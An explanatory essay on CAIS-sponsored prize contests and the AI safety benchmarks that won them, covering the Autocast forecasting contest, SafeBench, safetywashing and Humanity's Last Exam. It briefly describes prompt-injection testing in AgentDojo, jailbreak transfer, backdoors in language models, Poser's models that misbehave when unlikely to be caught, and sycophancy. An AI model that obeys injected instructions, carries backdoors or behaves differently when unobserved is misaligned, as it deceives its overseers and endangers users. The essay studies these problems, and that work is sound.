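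The contest's aim also fits the advice in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that making a model more accurate clearly improves its general capabilities, and recommend that safety researchers work on calibration and honesty instead.

*MOREBENCH* (2025), by researchers from several universities, the data company Scale AI and CAIS, tests how models reason about 1,000 morally ambiguous scenarios. In one, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal out of kindness, and the user asks whether to force it down. In another, an AI research agent could bend the reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote criteria for good reasoning about each case, 23,018 in all, with weights from −3 for a critical fault to +3 for a critical merit. Another language model checks the tested model's reasoning against these criteria. Reasoning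 that meets every desirable criterion and no undesirable one scores 100.

The researchers also checked whether the criteria favored one answer. Experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the two sets' average scores, 0.53 and 0.55, did not differ significantly. *MOREBENCH* therefore largely avoids having to decide whose moral verdict is correct, but it depends on the experts' view of good reasoning and on an imperfect grading model. The model's F1 score, a measure of how accurately it matched human experts' verdicts on whether each criterion was met, was about 76 out of 100 in its weakest category.

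Neither size nor success in mathematics, coding and science predicted how well the 2025 models did on *MOREBENCH*. The models also tended to favor two schools of ethics, Bentham's utilitarianism, which judges an act by its effect on total happiness, and Kant's ethics of duty. Every scenario in the benchmark is a dilemma, so a model that treated every question as a dilemma would not be penalized. The benchmark therefore cannot replace a test of the skill that CAIS offered prizes for in 2022, telling disputed cases from clear ones.

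### The Autocast forecasting contest

Autocast, the largest of the 2022 contests, had an announced prize fund of $625,000. Entrants built models to predict world events. One sample question asked whether North Korea would launch an intercontinental missile with an estimated range of at least 10,000 km before January 1, 2023. The contest grew out of a benchmark of the same name, which takes questions from forecasting tournaments and provides dated news articles, so that a model can answer an old question using only what people knew at the time.

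CAIS hoped that better forecasts of conflicts, pandemics and economic trends would help institutions make better decisions. Hendrycks and Mazeika count poor collective knowledge among the system-level risks that safety research should reduce. The critic who warned of safetywashing disagreed, and cited the sheet from a forecasting paper by Hendrycks's group, evidently the one that introduced Autocast, as an example of a weak case. This critic had spent about two years building a platform for forecasting questions about AI, but stopped after deciding that the work didn't really matter for alignment.

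Another difficulty is that Question 12 of the x-risk sheet is about whether the work advances general capabilities, and its first example is "general prediction". Autocast offered more than six times as much money for forecasting as the Moral Uncertainty Competition offered for recognizing moral ambiguity. A better forecaster may help a government avoid a war, but it may equally help a company or an army get what it wants. The contest would have had a clearer safety purpose if it had paid only for calibration, or for forecasts about AI risks.

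The contest's $100,000 warm-up round opened on September 14, 2022. Each team's place depended on its best submission's score on a combined metric. This rule can reward luck if teams submit many times, because the best of twenty similar attempts will usually score higher than the method would on average.

The contest's funding was uncertain by the end of 2022. After FTX collapsed, *Source of funding* (2022), a forum comment by the user hrosspet, asked whether any of the prize money came from FTX, since that would make it riskier to enter and win. The organizers replied on January 10, 2023 that they were still waiting for Open Philanthropy to decide whether to fund the contest, and that it might want to turn the contest into a NeurIPS 2023 competition. If Open Philanthropy declined, CAIS would pay for "the 125K round", presumably the warm-up, although the advertised figure was $100,000. Teams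 that started work in September had been competing for shares of $625,000, and CAIS's assurance covered a fifth of that.

The main round may never have taken place. Autocast's CodaLab page lists only the warm-up and shows no winners. It gives the warm-up's end date as April 17, 2023, two months after the original deadline.

Machine forecasting has improved considerably since then. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of results from the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that bots are close to the platform's community forecast in accuracy but still less accurate than professional forecasters. In a survey of bots from fall 2025, limiting how high or low a probability the bot could give was the practice that best distinguished the more successful winners.

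## SafeBench and other prizes for building tests

The contest for benchmark ideas that CAIS cancelled after FTX collapsed required only a short write-up explaining how a benchmark would work and how it would help reduce existential risk from AI. Entrants did not have to build a dataset or write code, although some testing would have helped the judges. Prizes were to be $50,000 to $100,000 each. The judges were Hendrycks and two other safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Collin Burns.

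Paying for proposals means that entrants do little work and lose little if they don't win, which addresses some of Wildeford's objections to prizes. The drawback is that a benchmark can fail for reasons that a proposal doesn't reveal. *Devising ML Metrics*, the Center for AI Safety's guide to benchmark design, lists cost, ease of use, resistance to gaming and connection to a real problem among the things a benchmark has to get right. Failing at any one of them may be enough to keep a benchmark from having an impact.

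A notice in *Race to the Top*, an essay on safety benchmarks, shows that CAIS used the name SafeBench for the cancelled contest. In March 2024, CAIS reused the name for a contest with half the money and stricter requirements.

### The rules of SafeBench

The new contest ran from March 25, 2024 to February 25, 2025, and CAIS announced the winners that April. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, paid for three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. Entrants had to submit a paper or a thorough write-up with source code. By default they also had to make their code and data public, but CAIS would decide case by case whether this applied to data on dangerous capabilities.

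Benchmarks released before the opening date could not enter. Anything released later could, whether or not its makers had built it for the contest.

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, the judges considered how clearly an entry assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be and how easily others could evaluate the results. *Challenges or prizes related to top problems*, a list of contests, gives three more criteria: fine-grained scores, appropriate difficulty and working code. The rules also required a clear separation between safety and capabilities. The judges were Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, Bo Li of the University of Chicago, Hendrycks, and Mark Greaves of AI2050, a program of the sponsor. They received nearly 100 entries, and robustness was the most popular category.

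### What the winners measure

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), one of the three first-prize winners, tests how well an AI agent can break into computer systems. Its 40 tasks come from professional capture-the-flag competitions, where teams race to find a weakness in a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a secret string, the flag. The agent works in an isolated environment, where it issues a command, reads the result and issues another, for up to 15 rounds in the original experiments. It scores 1 if it obtains the flag and 0 if it doesn't.

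Cybench rates a task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it in the original competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The best of the eight models tested in the 2024 paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven of the 40 tasks, or 17.5%. Without hints, no model solved a task that took the first team more than 11 minutes.

Zhang and colleagues also broke the tasks into steps, so that a model could earn partial credit for steps such as finding the faulty file. OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest on this measure, with 46.8%, although it had completed only 10% of the full tasks without guidance.

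AgentDojo tests whether agents obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in the data they read, an attack known as prompt injection. It simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the messaging service Slack. For example, the user might ask the agent to summarize unread email, and one message might contain an instruction to send the user's calendar to a stranger. *AgentDojo* (2024) has 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases.

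A program then checks the simulated environment to see, for example, whether the agent sent an email or moved money. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that this avoids relying on another language model to judge success. AgentDojo also measures whether the agent completed the user's task, since an agent that did nothing would be secure but useless.

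The third first-prize winner, *BackdoorLLM* (2024), is a benchmark for trojans, or backdoors, in language models. It provides a standard procedure for running different backdoor attacks and measuring their success, so that researchers can compare models and defenses on equal terms. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Winners*, its more than 200 experiments covered eight attacks and six model architectures. The US government's TrojAI program later described it as one of the first such benchmarks. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists several findings that BackdoorLLM made possible, including an indication that larger models might be more vulnerable to some backdoors.

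The five second-prize winners cover a wider range:

- CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit 40 critical vulnerabilities from the US National Vulnerability Database, in isolated copies of real web applications.
- JailBreakV tests whether prompts that get text-only models to break their safety rules also work on models that accept images. It has 28,000 test cases.
- Poser has 324 pairs of models. One model in each pair behaves well consistently, and the other misbehaves when it is unlikely to be caught. The task is to tell them apart from their internal workings alone, much as entrants did in the 2022 trojan contest.
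- The Situational Awareness Dataset has more than 13,000 questions on what a model knows about itself and its circumstances, such as whether it can recognize its own writing or tell a test from real use.
- BioLP-bench tests whether models can find and correct mistakes in biological laboratory protocols.

### Did the prize lead to new benchmarks?

Most of the winners were public long before the deadline.

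| Benchmark | Prize | First public version |
|---|---|---|
| JailBreakV | $20,000 | April 2024 |
| Poser | $20,000 | May 2024 |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | June 2024 |
| Situational Awareness Dataset | $20,000 | July 2024 |
| Cybench | $50,000 | August 2024 |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | August 2024 |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | August 2024 |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | March 2025 |

JailBreakV came out within two weeks of the contest's opening, so its makers must have done nearly all the work before they could have heard of the prize. CVE-Bench appeared about a month after the deadline. Of the winners, its timing best fits work prompted by the contest, though an academic conference deadline could also explain it. The dates don't show whether the contest prompted the others, because a team that published in August could have started in April.

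Available evidence suggests that two of the first-prize winners, Cybench and AgentDojo, would have been built without the prize. Open Philanthropy funded Cybench. Its lead author, Andy Zhang, told Stanford Law School in *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize* that the team had wanted "from day one" to make something that others could adopt. AgentDojo came from joint research by ETH Zurich and Invariant, a company that sells security tools for AI agents. Invariant Labs' *Invariant Research wins first prize of Center for AI Safety competition* (2025) announced the award and described the company's products, much as the makers of prizewinning farm machinery had used their medals in advertising.

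The size of the prizes also suggests that they had a small effect. About 100 entries competed for $250,000, an average of about $2,500 per entry, which pays for 50 hours of work at $50 an hour. Cybench had 27 authors, whose work included supplying a working solution for every task to prove that it was solvable. If they divided the $50,000 prize equally, each would get about $1,850. Before the winners were announced, an entry with an average chance of winning was worth less than $100 to each author.

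For someone with a finished benchmark, submitting the existing paper might take a few hours, and $2,500 is a good average return on that. The rules therefore made SafeBench most attractive to people who had already done the work, and for most of the winners it was a recognition prize. It may have meant more to people working alone, such as Igor Ivanov, the sole author of BioLP-bench, who did not have to split his $20,000. Some of the people behind the roughly 90 entries that won nothing may have started building benchmarks because of the prize, but it is unclear who they were or whether they continued.

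### Who used the winning benchmarks

The US AI Safety Institute, its British counterpart and Anthropic had all used Cybench to evaluate leading models before it won the award, so the award did not cause them to adopt it. Publicity would probably have made more difference to a lesser-known winner such as Poser, since, according to CAIS's design guide, the most used benchmarks are the most likely to gain further users.

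Researchers have continued to use Cybench. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a model's score and the time people took to solve the tasks to estimate what an attacker could do with the model. The method treats a model that solves 48% of the tasks as having solved the 48% that people solved fastest, and uses one of the harder tasks in that group to represent the model's ability. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares agents on 39 of the tasks by cost as well as success.

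But Cybench no longer separates the leading models. In April 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview that the model had solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks the company runs, in each of ten trials. Anthropic concluded that Cybench was no longer informative enough about frontier models. A summary of the card's chart, titled *Cybench*, gives 89% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Sonnet 4.6 and 100% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic also found that it had marked some successful answers as failures, so some of its previously published scores were too low.

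Zhang and colleagues intended Cybench to stay relevant "for years to come" and planned to add tasks. The original tasks were useful for testing the strongest models for less than two years, though they can still distinguish weaker ones. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that a coding model from Meta and three comparable models solved between 17% and 27% of the tasks, even with ten attempts at each.

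CVE-Bench is close to the same point. OpenAI runs 34 of its 40 environments, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), and gives the model neither the source code nor a description of the vulnerability. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored 93%, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). On ExploitGym, a newer collection of real vulnerabilities, the same model scored only 25% with a two-hour limit and 35% with a six-hour limit. Epoch AI used ExploitGym and another new test, ExploitBench, to show a gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that the older benchmarks had partly hidden. Both tests are among the four that Anthropic highlighted in its later system card for Claude Mythos 5.1.

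Some practitioners had given up on the public tests even earlier. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that his company had called them "totally saturated" by the end of 2025. With extra training and help from human experts, its agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. Armadin sells its own testing service, so Slater has a reason to belittle free alternatives, but the published scores support him.

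Researchers still use AgentDojo. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran it on 13 models from six providers. AI companies have also developed tests with automated attackers, which can keep looking for new weaknesses as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results against the company's own automated attacker and describes further testing with Gray Swan, a security company. By then, OpenAI had retired two of its older prompt-injection tests because recent models did too well on them.

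### Safetywashing and dangerous capabilities

In July 2024, four months after SafeBench opened, Hendrycks and other CAIS researchers published evidence that many safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. Their paper, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), argued that developers could use such benchmarks for the safetywashing that the critic of the x-risk sheets had feared.

They started with a table, B, of the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and put every benchmark on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. This combination, PC₁, accounted for 70.8% of the variation. The capabilities score of model *i* is

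(B · PC₁)ᵢ

and is high for models that do well across the board. Finally, they compared how the models ranked on this score with how they ranked on each safety benchmark, counting a higher safety score as safer. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other.

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with model capability. The correlation was 82.2% for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of only 67.5% with one another. But on a measure of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer, the correlation was −66.8%, so more capable models tended to behave worse.

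The formula used to score a test can matter as much as the test's subject. Calibration, which the Moral Uncertainty Competition was meant to reward, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy under one common measure, the Brier score, and 20.1% under another.

One objection is that more capable models tend to be newer and may have had more safety training. The correlation would then partly reflect how companies happened to build their models, and could change. Ren and colleagues caution that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

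Half of SafeBench's winners openly measure capabilities. Cybench, CVE-Bench and BioLP-bench measure skills that could help someone do harm, and the Situational Awareness Dataset measures knowledge that could help a model behave differently when it is being tested. A high score on any of these is a reason for concern, whereas the usual convention, described in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), is to treat the highest-scoring models as the state of the art. These benchmarks also fit awkwardly with SafeBench's criterion that progress on a benchmark should be beneficial, since a model that improves on Cybench is better at hacking.

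Researchers can make models safer by improving results on the other four. AgentDojo, JailBreakV and BackdoorLLM measure vulnerability to attack, and Poser measures how well people can detect a deceptive model.

There is still a good case for rewarding tests of dangerous capability. A high Cybench score makes a model look more dangerous, so a developer can hardly use it to present a larger model as safer. Such tests also help companies and governments decide when they need stronger precautions. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. OpenAI tightened its internal security after concluding that GPT-6 Astra might reach the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. By then both companies needed harder tests than Cybench, but in 2024 and 2025 it was one of the few public measures of how close models were getting to such hacking ability.

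The drawback of a public test is that anyone can train against it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that releasing Cybench might speed up the development of stronger hacking agents. They released it anyway, arguing that defenders could use the same tools, that similar code was already available and that governments lacked systematic evidence. Slater's account of how quickly his company beat the public tests shows that their concern was reasonable. SafeBench increased this risk by requiring public code and data by default, although CAIS could make an exception for dangerous data.

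### Paying for questions that models get wrong

CAIS also worked with Scale AI on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The prizes went to individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. CAIS's *CAIS Field Building* invited people to think of something that "would stump current artificial intelligence (AI) systems". Scale AI provided a pool of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. CAIS's *Competition Terms* required questions to be the entrants' own work, assigned the judging to organizers from both groups, and barred Scale AI's employees from winning.

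These prizes are more likely than SafeBench's to have caused new work, because a specialist could write a question in an afternoon and even $500 is fair payment for that. But by Ren and colleagues' standard, an exam in academic knowledge is a test of general capability rather than of safety in the narrow sense. Safety researchers can use it to track how fast AI is advancing.

The organizers first tried each question on leading models and kept those the models got wrong, which human experts then reviewed. But a model can fail because the question is hard or because the official answer is wrong. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong official answers, and the models correctly answer 90% of the other 950. The filter removes 855 sound questions and leaves 95. It removes almost none of the faulty ones, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. The share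 of questions with wrong official answers rises from 5% to about 34% before the human review.

Some wrong answers do seem to have passed the filter. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The organizers responded with their own review, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health. Neither figure shows that the money attracted careless or dishonest entries, since the filter could have produced this many errors from honest mistakes. But a wrong official answer could easily make the models fail a question, and once they had failed, the prizes gave question writers no reason to look for their own mistakes.
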